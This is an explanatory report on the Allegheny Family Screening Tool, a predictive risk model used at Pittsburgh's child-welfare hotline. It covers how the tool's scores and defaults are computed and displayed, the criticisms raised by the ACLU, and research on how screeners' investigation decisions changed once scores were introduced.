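# How child-welfare hotline screeners respond to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's risk scores

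## Deciding which hotline reports to investigate

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. Reports of suspected child abuse or neglect there go to a hotline at the county's Department of Human Services. A call screener takes down the details and recommends whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, screeners have also been able to consult a risk score, which a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) computes from county records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the AFST as the first automated predictive model to assist decisions in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build it under contract to the county.

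Screeners and their supervisors can go against the tool's risk score, and often do, so the hotline is a good place to see how experienced staff respond to an algorithm's predictions and whether they notice when one is wrong.

### One report, from the call to the outcome

Suppose a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed, and a teacher has smelled alcohol on the child's mother at the school gate. The teacher can call the county directly or call the state hotline, ChildLine, whose staff email the allegation to the county. According to the listings service PA 211, callers to the county line may stay anonymous. In *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, the journalist Dan Hurley (2018) describes the screeners working in 12 cubicles in a former factory that they shared with the county police.

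Pennsylvania sorts every such report, or referral, which may concern several children, into one of two legal classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse (such as beatings or sexual abuse) or severe neglect. The county must investigate all of them and must begin within 24 hours. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, such as poor supervision, unsafe housing, truancy, or a parent's drug or alcohol use, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. A CPS investigation can put a person's name on a state register of abusers, but a GPS investigation cannot, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). CPS referrals made up about 21% of the total before the tool was introduced and 18% afterwards. The teacher's report would almost certainly be a GPS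 referral, so screeners would have to decide whether to investigate it.

Processing a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The screener questions the caller, may phone a doctor or another school, finds out who lives in the household, and looks up each person in county records. The screener then rates the risk and the child's immediate safety and gives a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

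Staff can screen the referral out, which closes it without an investigation, or screen it in, which opens one. They can also order a field screen, a home visit to check on the child before they decide. Until 2016 the county required a field screen before staff could screen out a GPS referral involving a child of six or younger, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment happen at those ages. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered the age limit to three. The teacher's seven-year-old is too old for either version of the rule and has no younger siblings, so staff could close this referral without a home visit.

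If a report is screened in, an investigator from a regional office visits the family, talks to relatives and teachers, and may collect medical information. The investigator never sees the risk score. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which the county calls accepting the family for service. If they open one, a social worker may monitor the family, or the family may receive voluntary or mandatory services. In the most serious cases, a court orders the child removed from the home.

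*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) looked at referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county began using the tool. Of the referrals that the county investigated, 63% led to no service, 18% were accepted for service, and 19% were connected to a case already open on the family. Removal is less common. Under the tool's first version, about 9% of general protective services (GPS) investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

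### Why the county has to choose

The county screens in a little under half of its GPS referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a rate of 44% for 2010 to 2019. Including CPS referrals raises it to 53%, which is close to the national average. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a rate of about 45% both before and after the tool was introduced. They suggest this is probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

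An earlier episode fits that explanation. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened its definition of abuse and its list of mandated reporters, who must by law report suspected abuse. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) records that referrals rose and the share that the county screened in began to fall. One would expect this if the number of investigators had not kept up with the number of calls. With capacity more or less fixed, screeners are in effect ranking families against one another, because investigating one family takes time that another might have needed.

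The worst outcome of wrongly screening out a referral is a child's death. The developers' methodology report, in the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), identifies 21 children whom maltreatment killed or critically injured more than 50 days after an earlier referral about them. The county had screened out 10 of the 21. It screened out 52% of all GPS referrals over roughly the same years. Although 21 cases are too few to show much, they suggest that screening barely distinguished these children from the rest. Erin Dalton, the department's director, told the public broadcaster WITF that reviews of serious cases often turned up an earlier call that the county had screened out.

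A wrong screen-in does harm that is harder to count. An official comes to the door, questions the family and speaks to people who know them, and the parents may fear losing their child. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the tool's ethics for the county before its launch, pointed out that people labelled as a risk are stigmatised for things they may never do, and that the label is often given to people who are already looked down on. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that some of the concerns behind GPS calls come from poverty and are not signs of abuse. The teacher's hungry pupil could be one of these cases. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a critic of the tool, argues that needless intervention also makes it harder to find the few children in real danger. If he is right, a county that investigates too freely will also miss more of the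 severe cases.

How to weigh one mistake against the other is a question of values, and the facts are less clear-cut than the labels imply. An investigation can lead to help that a family wants, so one that ends without a removal was not necessarily a waste. Dare and Gambrill argued that because somebody has to make these decisions with or without a model, a tool's errors should be judged only in comparison with the errors of whatever it would replace.

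### Screening before the score

Before the tool was introduced, screeners relied on their professional judgement to decide which reports to investigate. Since 1998 the county has pooled records from its services in a Data Warehouse, where screeners could look up earlier child-welfare reports, arrests, and use of public mental-health or addiction services for each person named in a referral. The county expected screeners to review these records but had no way to confirm that they had done so, and it gave them little guidance on how to weigh the information, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

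One referral can name a child, siblings, two parents, an alleged perpetrator and other adults in the house, each with a history in several systems. As a result, the tool's developers said, a father's recent trouble with the law might move staff towards investigating in one child's case, while they might ignore the same fact in another's. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they mainly relied on the child's age and the allegation.

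Screeners also learned little about their own accuracy because they did not find out what happened to the families they had recommended for investigation or screened out, except in rare cases after a death or near-death. Allegheny used no assessment tool before 2016, although around two thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that workers fill in by hand.

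According to the department's 2019 evaluation summary, before the tool was introduced, screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors, who made the decisions. Afterward, screeners took a larger part in recommending what to do. A comparison of decisions before and after August 2016 therefore reflects this change in the screeners' role as well as any effect of the scores.

### Why the county wanted a score

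In a later research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) listed three aims for the tool: to miss fewer children in conditions that could lead to maltreatment, to spare families an intrusive investigation where maltreatment was unlikely, and to have screeners use data more consistently. In support, it most often cites a finding on its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that staff under the old practice screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

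"Highest-risk" here means that the model, applied to old referrals, would have scored them highest. The 27% therefore measures how often staff disagreed with the model, and it is an error rate only if the model was right. The department has some evidence that it was. Among children in the model's highest-risk group, nine in ten of those screened out were referred again within two years, and half of those screened in went into foster care within two years. Among the lowest-risk referrals that staff screened in, only 1% led to a placement.

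That is good evidence that the model could distinguish families by their long-run prospects, but weaker evidence that any particular screen-out was a mistake. The score summarises a family's history, and the county told screeners in training that it does not reflect the current allegation. A screener who closes a trivial complaint about a family with a terrible record may have a sound reason for going against the score.

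The county's 48% figure for the lowest-risk group is less certain than its 27% figure for the highest-risk group. In the developers' methodology report, staff screened out 25% of the highest-risk group, close to the county's figure, but screened in only 24% of the low-risk group. A different cut-off for "lowest-risk" may explain the gap. The gap matters because the county screened in about 48% of all GPS referrals in those years. If the rate for the lowest-risk families was also 48%, screeners were screening them in as often as families overall. If it was 24%, they were already screening them in half as often, which left less for the score to correct.

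### Leaning on a machine, or ignoring it

One way a score could mislead screeners is by pulling their own estimates of risk towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. For example, a screener who would have called a family's risk moderate might call it high after seeing a score of 18.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong, often because people have not looked at that information or thought about it. For example, a screener might see the score and stop reading the family's records, which would have contradicted it. The bias can lead to an error of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a screener closes a referral with a score of 3 although the file shows that a court once removed an older sibling. It can also lead to an error of commission, where someone acts on a false alarm,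 as when a screener sends an investigator to a family with a score of 20 although the caller's account and the records both suggest that the child is safe.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is disregarding a machine's output even when it would help. People tend to develop it after seeing the machine make a mistake. For example, a screener who once saw a score of 19 for a family that was plainly doing well might ignore all later scores, even accurate ones.

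Earlier research does not clearly predict whether hotline screeners will show automation bias or algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of automation bias have mostly dealt with diagnosis of existing conditions, as when pilots read cockpit instruments or clinicians look for disease. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly dealt with predictions about the future, such as how well business students will do on their course. The AFST makes a prediction, which suggests that screeners will be averse to it. But they handle complicated files under time pressure, and both factors tend to make people rely more on a machine.

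Evidence from real workplaces could help settle the matter, but there is little of it. Most experiments on these tendencies use laboratory tasks with volunteers or online workers, who face no consequences when a made-up case goes wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that even real screeners would treat a hypothetical call as they treat a real allegation of abuse. Ordinary hotline records don't show why a screener's decision matched the score. A screener who sees a high score and recommends an investigation may have deferred to the score or reached the same view independently.

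To separate the two, a researcher needs cases in which the score is wrong and the other information is right. Nobody could ethically create such cases, because a false low score on a real referral might leave a child in danger, and a false high one would send an investigator to a family for no reason. Withholding true scores at random is easier to defend, and some agencies in Colorado later did so. Allegheny decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. However, a fault in the data fed to the model accidentally provided the rarer evidence by showing screeners wrong scores during their ordinary work.

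## How the risk score is calculated, shown and turned into a default

### From records to a prediction for each child

The AFST uses records that screeners could already look up in the county's Data Warehouse. In 2017 the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. When a screener runs the tool, it draws on the warehouse's records on everyone on the referral: the alleged victim, other children in the home, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. These records include earlier child-welfare referrals, stays in the county jail, juvenile probation, use of public mental-health or addiction services and, since late 2018, birth records.

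Allegheny County Department of Human Services left race out of the tool's inputs because including it did not make the predictions more accurate, but acknowledges that other inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with race. The tool gives no score if the data warehouse has nothing beyond basic facts, such as age, sex and address, for anyone on a referral. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals got no score for this reason.

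For each child separately, the current model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each input *x* has a weight *w*, which the developers estimated from past cases. The model adds up the weighted inputs and a constant:

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

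It then turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

An input with a positive weight raises the child's predicted risk, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

The developers built the second version of the model from 82,211 records of children on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, with 451 possible inputs for each, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services methodology report. They trained and tested it only on the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated. A technique called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, left 126 inputs in the model. Because the training data excluded referrals that staff had screened out, the model's predictions are probably less reliable for families like those.

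The developers measured accuracy by comparing pairs of children, one whom a court later removed and one who stayed at home. The second version of the tool gave the removed child the higher risk in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The developers initially reported 77% to 78% for the first version, but the corrected figure was 70%. The initial figure was too high because some siblings of children in the training data had ended up in the test data.

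### Twenty bands and one maximum

The tool converts each child's predicted probability into a score from 1 to 20, and screeners never see the probability. To set the scale, the developers ranked the predictions for children on the old referrals and split the ranking into 20 groups of equal size. A new child whose predicted risk would fall in the top 5% of that ranking scores 20, a child in the next 5% scores 19, and so on down to 1.

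A score therefore gives a child's rank among earlier referred children, and a high rank can go with a moderate probability. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool's design by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, reports that courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20. Dividing children into equal-sized groups also doesn't make the steps in risk between scores equal. Two children with adjacent scores may have almost the same predicted probability if one is just above a boundary and the other just below it.

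The screener sees only the highest score among the children in a referral. The GPS referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied involve 2.3 children on average, so high scores are more common among referrals than among children. The scores were set so that 18 to 20 cover 15% of children in the development data. In 2019, however, the department put 24% of referrals in its high-risk category, which requires a maximum score of at least 18 and a child below an age limit. A screener who took an 18 to mean that a family was in the riskiest 15% of referrals would overestimate how unusual the family was.

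### What the score predicts

The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, combined two models. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that each child received two scores, one for the risk of removal within two years if the county investigated and one for the risk of a new referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score any child had on either model. For example, if an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15.

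The developers dropped the re-referral model in the second version because it had only a weak link to serious abuse and neglect. Parents in a custody dispute, for instance, may prompt repeated calls about the same complaint. Screeners also found the model's high scores unconvincing, and the developers worried that it overrepresented Black children, because racial disproportion is greatest at the referral stage.

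At the same time, the developers removed public-benefit records and most mental-health and addiction fields, because the agencies supplying them had changed how they recorded the data. They added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. The county had originally left the allegation out so that the model would estimate long-term risk and the screener would assess the new complaint. Adding it gave staff more confidence in the score. But the score now partly reflects the new complaint, so a screener who also weighs the seriousness of the allegation may be counting some of it twice.

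The county's current web page describes the score as the estimated likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model predicts something narrower, removal by a court, and children can suffer harm that no official discovers. The ACLU researchers object that a model of removals predicts what the agency will do. The county replies that a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of county staff.

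The developers also checked the scores against hospital records, which do not depend on child-welfare decisions. After a high-risk referral, children had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury, and 1.46 times the odds of one for abusive injury, compared with other referred children. As a control, the developers looked at cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and reported no strong link. That is true for all children combined, but among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury. Children with high scores do seem more likely to be hurt, but some of the association may reflect general ill health or more frequent hospital use.

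### The high-risk and low-risk defaults

The county attaches a default decision to some scores. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The county chose this cut-off to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. On an older web page, the county says staff must investigate these referrals, but supervisors could override the flag and did so for more than a third of them.

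The second version replaced this flag with a "High-Risk Protocol" and added a "Low-Risk Protocol". *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) dates further changes, including a wider low-risk category, to 26 October 2019. The rules in the last row below match those in the department's 2024 research review.

| Period | Score that counts | Default is to investigate | Default is to screen out |
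|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Highest removal or re-referral score | Any removal score of 18 or more | None |
| December 2018 to October 2019 | Highest removal score | 18 or more, with a child under 16 on the referral | 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or over |
| Since late October 2019 | Highest removal score | 18 or more, with a child under 16 on the referral | 12 or less, with every child aged 7 or over |

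Published accounts differ slightly. Some give the high-risk age limit as 16 or younger, and one puts the first low-risk cut-off a point lower. A summary by the ACLU of Florida combines the older low-risk cut-off with the newer age limit.

Dates are more reliable than version numbers because sources number the versions differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the third version began in July 2019, but the ACLU researchers call the model running in early 2021 "V2.1" and its successor "V3".

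The high-risk default is harder to override than the low-risk one. To screen out a high-risk referral, the supervisor must override the default and give a written justification. A low-risk referral comes with a recommendation to screen out, but staff can screen it in without special approval from a supervisor. The remaining referrals, 72% of the total by the department's 2019 figures, have no default. For these, the screener sees the score on a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, and the decision is entirely up to staff.

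### A number or a notice

Accounts of what screeners see for the riskiest families seem to conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a numeric score, along with guidelines that strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a notice labeled "High Risk Protocol" with no number.

The two papers most likely differ because they describe different versions of the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied its early period, when screeners saw the maximum score on a thermometer-shaped display, with the flag added to it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services redesigned the display for the second version, which it dates to December 2018. From then on, a notice replaced the number for high-risk and low-risk referrals, and only referrals in between still showed a score.

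Until late 2018, a screener with a flagged referral could both anchor on a number such as 19 and defer to the flag. Since then, the screener has not known whether a flagged family scored 18 or 20, so the tool can influence the decision only through the default and the words "high risk." Screeners can still anchor on a number for referrals in the middle range. Evidence from 2016 and 2017 about how staff responded to numbers may therefore not apply to high-risk referrals since late 2018.

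### One point that changes the default

Suppose the seven-year-old whose teacher called the hotline has two older siblings, aged 11 and 14. Under the current rules, the tool might give the three children scores of 6, 10 and 17. The screener sees only the 17, near the red end of the bar, with no recommendation.

Now suppose the warehouse also has a record of the mother, the alleged perpetrator, using a public mental-health service. In the county's data, the ACLU researchers found people whose inputs to the 2021 model were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record. Scores were up to three points higher when there was a record. If the record raises the 14-year-old's score from 17 to 18, the high-risk notice replaces the number. Investigation becomes the default, and the supervisor needs a written reason to close the referral. The teacher's report has not changed,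 and the 14-year-old's predicted risk may have risen only slightly.

The child with the highest score can be 16 or older. If the eldest were 17 and scored 18, the default would still be triggered because the younger two are on the same referral.

In the first version, by contrast, if the 14-year-old had a re-referral score of 19, the screener would have seen 19 whether the removal score was 17 or 18. Only the flag would have changed, because it depended on the removal score alone. A screener in 2017 could therefore have seen two referrals with the same score, one flagged and one not.

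If none of the three children scored above 12, the tool would now recommend closing the referral. Before late October 2019 it would not have, because the two younger children were under 12 years old.

### When staff see the score

Screeners are meant to finish their own review of the case before they run the tool, and they must run it before a decision is final. This order should reduce anchoring, since screeners can form their own estimate first. But they make their recommendation after seeing the score and can change their minds, so anchoring is still possible.

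Staff have not always followed the procedure. In late 2017, they were short-staffed and getting more calls than usual, so they began sorting referrals by how serious the allegation sounded before doing a full review or running the tool. Some referrals they had put aside as probably not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high-risk scores. The department says it was lucky to notice, because it had no monitoring in place and frontline managers had not reported the problem. It has since given supervisors a way to track how long each referral waits for a score and a decision.

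Investigators and the caseworkers who work with families afterwards never see the score, according to the department's research review, published in April 2024. The courts don't see it either, according to the department's 2019 account. If investigators knew that a family had scored 20, they might look harder for reasons to remove a child, and the prediction would help cause the outcome it predicted. In 2019 the department considered sharing scores with managers of investigations.

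Withholding the score only partly removes its influence on outcomes, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal. The ACLU researchers call this a feedback loop because the tool affects the outcome its developers use to judge its accuracy.

### The ACLU researchers' objections

The ACLU researchers obtained the county's development data, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. They argue that the developers made policy decisions as if they were technical details. They also object that, with 20 bands, a rank in the top 5% sounds more alarming than the probability behind it.

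The researchers also object to using the highest score in the household, which they say treats families as "risky by association". Their example is a referral about a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings score 10 and 18. The tool could show all three scores, or only the alleged victim's, but under the county's rules the screener sees a high-risk label for the whole family. When the researchers applied these rules to referrals from 2010 to 2014, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households would have received the label. The ACLU of Florida's summary says only that using the highest score "could have" led to inequity, because those referrals predate the tool.

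Before the tool existed, county staff already had to assess every child on a referral. That is a good reason to score every child and not only the alleged victim, but it doesn't explain why screeners should see one score when the tool has calculated three. Showing a single score also complicates claims about accuracy, because the developers mostly tested predictions for individual children, while screeners act on one result for the household. When the ACLU researchers measured performance by household, they sometimes found lower accuracy and more false alarms.

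Their third objection is to the choice of records. Public databases cover people who rely on public services but miss those who pay for private treatment. Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, so a family can't change them. When the researchers retrained the model without the juvenile-probation data, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out all the "ever in" inputs gave the same 73.7%.

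The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county has defended its choices in other documents. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the ethicists Dare and Gambrill that failing to use a tool more accurate than existing practice would itself raise serious ethical issues. It has also said that every input to the first version had significant predictive power, and that contact with public services does not always count against a family. For 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score.

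The retraining results weaken this defence for individual records. The model may well be more accurate than unaided staff and still be almost as accurate without the juvenile-probation data, in which case accuracy alone cannot justify including them. The county could answer that an average over all pairs of children gives little information about the top of the scale, where the default applies and a small change in ranking can decide whether a family gets the label. The ACLU's own figures suggest that the top of the scale does shift, since the share of families with a probation history in the high-risk group fell by more than 10% without the probation data. Judging whether that change is an improvement would require knowing how many of the families who lost the label later had a child removed.

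## How decisions changed once screeners were given scores

After the county launched the tool in August 2016, staff investigated about the same share of referrals as before, but they screened in more of the families with the highest scores and fewer of the rest. The score and the high-risk flag could both have caused this change. The score only gives staff information, while the flag also makes screening in the default.

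### Which referrals staff investigated

In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals from before the tool's launch (January 2015 to July 2016) with referrals from after it (August 2016 to December 2017). They published a fuller analysis of the same period in 2022. No scores existed before the launch, and an input error made some of the later ones wrong, so the researchers calculated the score each referral should have had, called the assessed score. If staff had ignored the tool, the relationship between assessed scores and decisions would have stayed the same after the launch.

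Screening decisions became more closely related to predicted risk after the tool's launch. In their 2022 analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a referral as meriting a flag if at least one child had an assessed removal score of 18 or more. Staff screened in 65% of these referrals for investigation before the launch and 77% afterwards. For all other referrals, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from four percentage points to 28.

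The researchers also found that the correlation between the assessed score and the screen-in rate rose from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the rates lay exactly on a rising straight line. Since 0.90 is already high, staff must have been screening in higher-risk families more often, on average, before they saw any scores.

The overall screen-in rate in this sample fell from 63% to 57%, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call relatively stable. The county can carry out only so many investigations, so investigating more of the highest-risk families means investigating fewer others. The 12-point fall among other referrals may reflect that limit, so it doesn't show that screeners were reassured by low scores.

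### Why the two papers give different rates

In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues gave lower rates throughout than the later paper did. The overall rate was about 45%, and the rate for cases that merited a flag rose from 58% to 71%. That 13-point rise is close to the 12-point rise in the later paper.

Both papers leave out referrals that the county must investigate, referrals about families already under investigation and, after the launch, the 7% to 8% of referrals without a score. The 2020 paper's data has one record for each child, with 27,575 records from 11,802 referrals, so a family with four children has four times the weight of a family with one. The 2022 paper counts each referral once, with 12,680 before the launch and 10,946 after it.

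The difference in units probably doesn't explain the gap. To turn 63% into 45%, staff would have to screen in large families much less often than small ones, even though large families are more likely to include a child with a high score. Neither paper explains the gap. The 2020 level is closer to the 44% that Rittenhouse and colleagues found for GPS referrals and to the 45% that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the county's outside evaluators at Stanford University, found among children referred between January 2015 and July 2016. The changes in the 2022 paper are therefore more trustworthy than its levels.

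### Other possible causes

To check whether decisions were already changing before the tool launched, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a placebo test that compared two periods when screeners had no scores, 2015 and the first seven months of 2016. Screen-in rates were similar in both periods across the whole risk scale. The researchers also repeated the main comparison using only screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch. Decisions still followed the scores more closely afterwards, so staff turnover cannot explain the result.

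The timing is also consistent with an effect from the tool. In the 2020 paper, the monthly screen-in rate for cases that merited a flag jumped in the month the tool launched and stayed higher.

These checks make a gradual drift unlikely, but they can't rule out other changes the county made at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) wrote that there appeared to be none, but *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) lists several. The county gave screeners a larger role, lowered the age limit for compulsory home visits, and began to require a home visit before staff could screen out a family with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. Earlier referrals are among the model's inputs, so many of these families probably had high scores. The home-visit requirement for these families could have raised their screen-in rate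 even if nobody had looked at a score.

The two research teams also disagree about the trend before the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used an interrupted time-series analysis, which fits one line to the monthly rates before a change and another to the rates after it, then compares their levels and slopes. They found that the share of children screened in had been falling before August 2016 and largely stopped falling once the tool was in use, even though the number of children on GPS referrals rose from about 1,600 to about 1,900 a month.

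If the rate would have kept falling without the tool, the simple comparison understates the rise among the highest-risk referrals and overstates how much the tool lowered the rate for the rest. The placebo test showed little sign of such a decline, although it analyzed referrals, whereas Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince analyzed children. A general decline also would not explain why the rate rose for the highest-risk families.

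### The regression model

Referrals before and after the launch could also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of allegation or the screeners on duty. De-Arteaga and colleagues adjusted for these differences with a logistic regression, the method behind the tool itself. Here it estimates the probability *p* that staff screen in a referral:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*M* + β₃*D* + β₄*SD* + β₅*MD* + *E* + month + screener + allegation

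*S* is the assessed score, from 1 to 20. *M* is 1 if the referral merited a flag and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 after the launch and 0 before it. The products *SD* and *MD* are interaction terms that let the score's and flag's relationships with decisions change after the launch. *E* stands for four more terms that apply only where the shown score or flag was wrong.

The last three items are fixed effects, which give each calendar month, each screener and each type of allegation its own constant. Without them, the estimate of the tool's effect could include differences that come from, say, a lenient screener taking more calls. Months are included because teachers report more during the school year, and allegations because staff more readily investigate some kinds, such as a child left without a caregiver.

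| Term | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 0.064 | 0.054 to 0.075 | Effect of one more point of assessed score before the launch |
| *M* | −0.216 | −0.312 to −0.120 | Extra effect of meriting a flag before the launch |
| *D* | −0.620 | −0.984 to −0.257 | Change after the launch for referrals that merited no flag |
| *SD* | −0.002 | −0.026 to 0.023 | Change in the effect of one more point |
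| *MD* | 1.170 | 0.985 to 1.355 | Change in the extra effect of meriting a flag |

The estimates are in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a screen-in divided by the probability of a screen-out, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Before the launch, each point on the scale multiplied the odds by about 1.07. Afterwards the figure was almost the same, because the score-by-deployment term (*SD*) is close to zero. The flag-by-deployment term (*MD*) multiplied the odds by about 3.2.

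For example, a referral that merited a flag and had a 65% chance of being investigated before the launch had odds of 65/35, or 1.86. The natural logarithm of 1.86 is 0.62. Adding −0.620 for the general change and 1.170 for the flag gives log-odds of 1.17, or a probability of about 76%. With only the general change, the probability would have dropped to 50%. A referral that merited no flag and started at 61% would drop to about 46%.

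The actual rates after the launch were 77% and 49%. They differ a little from these results, mainly because the calculation assumes the shown score was correct and starts from an average rate.

Other methods gave similar results. A linear version of the model puts the extra rise for referrals that merited a flag at about 20 percentage points, and its score-by-deployment term is again near zero. The researchers also fitted the model to a shorter period, comparing May to July 2016 with December 2016 to February 2017. They skipped the first four months of the tool's use because it had displayed newborns' scores as 0 until the end of November. In this sample of 3,850 referrals, the flag-by-deployment term was 1.528 and the score-by-deployment term was −0.014.

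### Whether the flag or the number changed decisions

For the tool's first version, the evidence doesn't clearly support concluding from these two terms that the default changed decisions and the score itself did not.

The main difficulty is that *M* records whether a referral merited a flag, and screeners often did not see one. Because of the input error, they saw a flag on only 891 of the 2,849 referrals that merited it, but they screened in the other 1,958 at about the same rate. The default can't have influenced decisions on referrals where it never appeared, so something else must have raised the rate for most of these families.

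De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that screeners may have reacted to the scores they saw, which were still fairly high for most of the referrals with a missing flag, since only 10% were wrong by more than five points. The second is that the tool's arrival may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history in the county's records, whatever appeared on the screen. If the second explanation is right, both the flag and the score mattered less than they seem to.

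Screeners also responded to the score in a way that the near-zero estimate doesn't show. The researchers refitted the model repeatedly, each time giving most weight to referrals near a different point on the scale. The estimates varied, so a single slope doesn't describe the whole scale. Before the launch, the screen-in rate rose steeply with the score among low-scoring referrals and hardly at all among high-scoring ones. Afterwards, it rose at a similar pace throughout, which means staff distinguished more among high-scoring families once they had the scores. A model that allowed the relationship to curve showed the same pattern.

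Screeners also differed in how they responded. Of the seven who handled at least 500 referrals in each period, three were already making decisions that closely followed the assessed score, and the launch barely changed that. The other four followed it more closely afterwards. An average across screeners understates how much those four changed.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar unevenness in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, in which the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, a single slope for the whole scale would understate how much the more extreme scores influenced them.

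The regression result also calls for caution because it is based on the assessed score, while screeners could react only to the shown score. After the launch, the two matched exactly in just 22% of referrals, although most of the errors were small. Random errors in a measurement tend to make its estimated effect look weaker, so the regression could fail to detect a real response to the shown score.

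After the tool was deployed, the screen-in rate rose more for referrals that merited a flag than for others with similar maximum scores. The researchers could make this comparison because the first version's flag depended only on the removal score, so some referrals with high maximum scores merited no flag. The difference was large in every part of the scale where they could estimate it. It could be an effect of the flag, or of the troubled histories that produce a high removal score.

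De-Arteaga and colleagues decided against comparing cases just below the cut-off with cases just above it, which is the usual way to test whether a flag changes decisions. The comparison works only if families with removal scores of 17 and 18 are nearly alike, so that a jump in investigations between them would be due to the flag. But many of the model's inputs are counts or yes-or-no facts, so one additional fact can raise a family's score sharply, and families on either side of the cut-off may differ in important ways.

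It is unclear whether screeners saw a score on referrals flagged for mandatory screen-in. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the flag as appearing in addition to the score, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote in 2019 that the screen displayed either a mandatory screen-in or a score. If they are right, screeners never saw a score on a flagged referral, even in the first version of the tool.

### Clearer evidence from the later version

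The redesigned tool allows a better comparison because it shows a notice instead of a number for high-risk referrals. In their 2023 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with those referred between late October 2019 and early October 2020. They applied the newer model to the earlier referrals to see which group each child would have been in. The rates below adjust for differences in age, race, sex, referral history and other factors.

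| What the screener sees under the later version | Screened in before any tool | Screened in under the later version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk notice, default to screen out | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Score of 1 to 9, no default | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Score of 10 to 14, no default | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| Score of 15 to 20, no default | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk notice, default to investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

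Before the tool, staff screened in the groups in the last two rows at rates only three percentage points apart. Under the later version, the rates were almost 26 points apart. Most referrals in the fourth row would have scores of 15 to 17, since a score of 18 or more usually triggers the notice. Screeners saw a number near the red end of the bar for these families, but the screen-in rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

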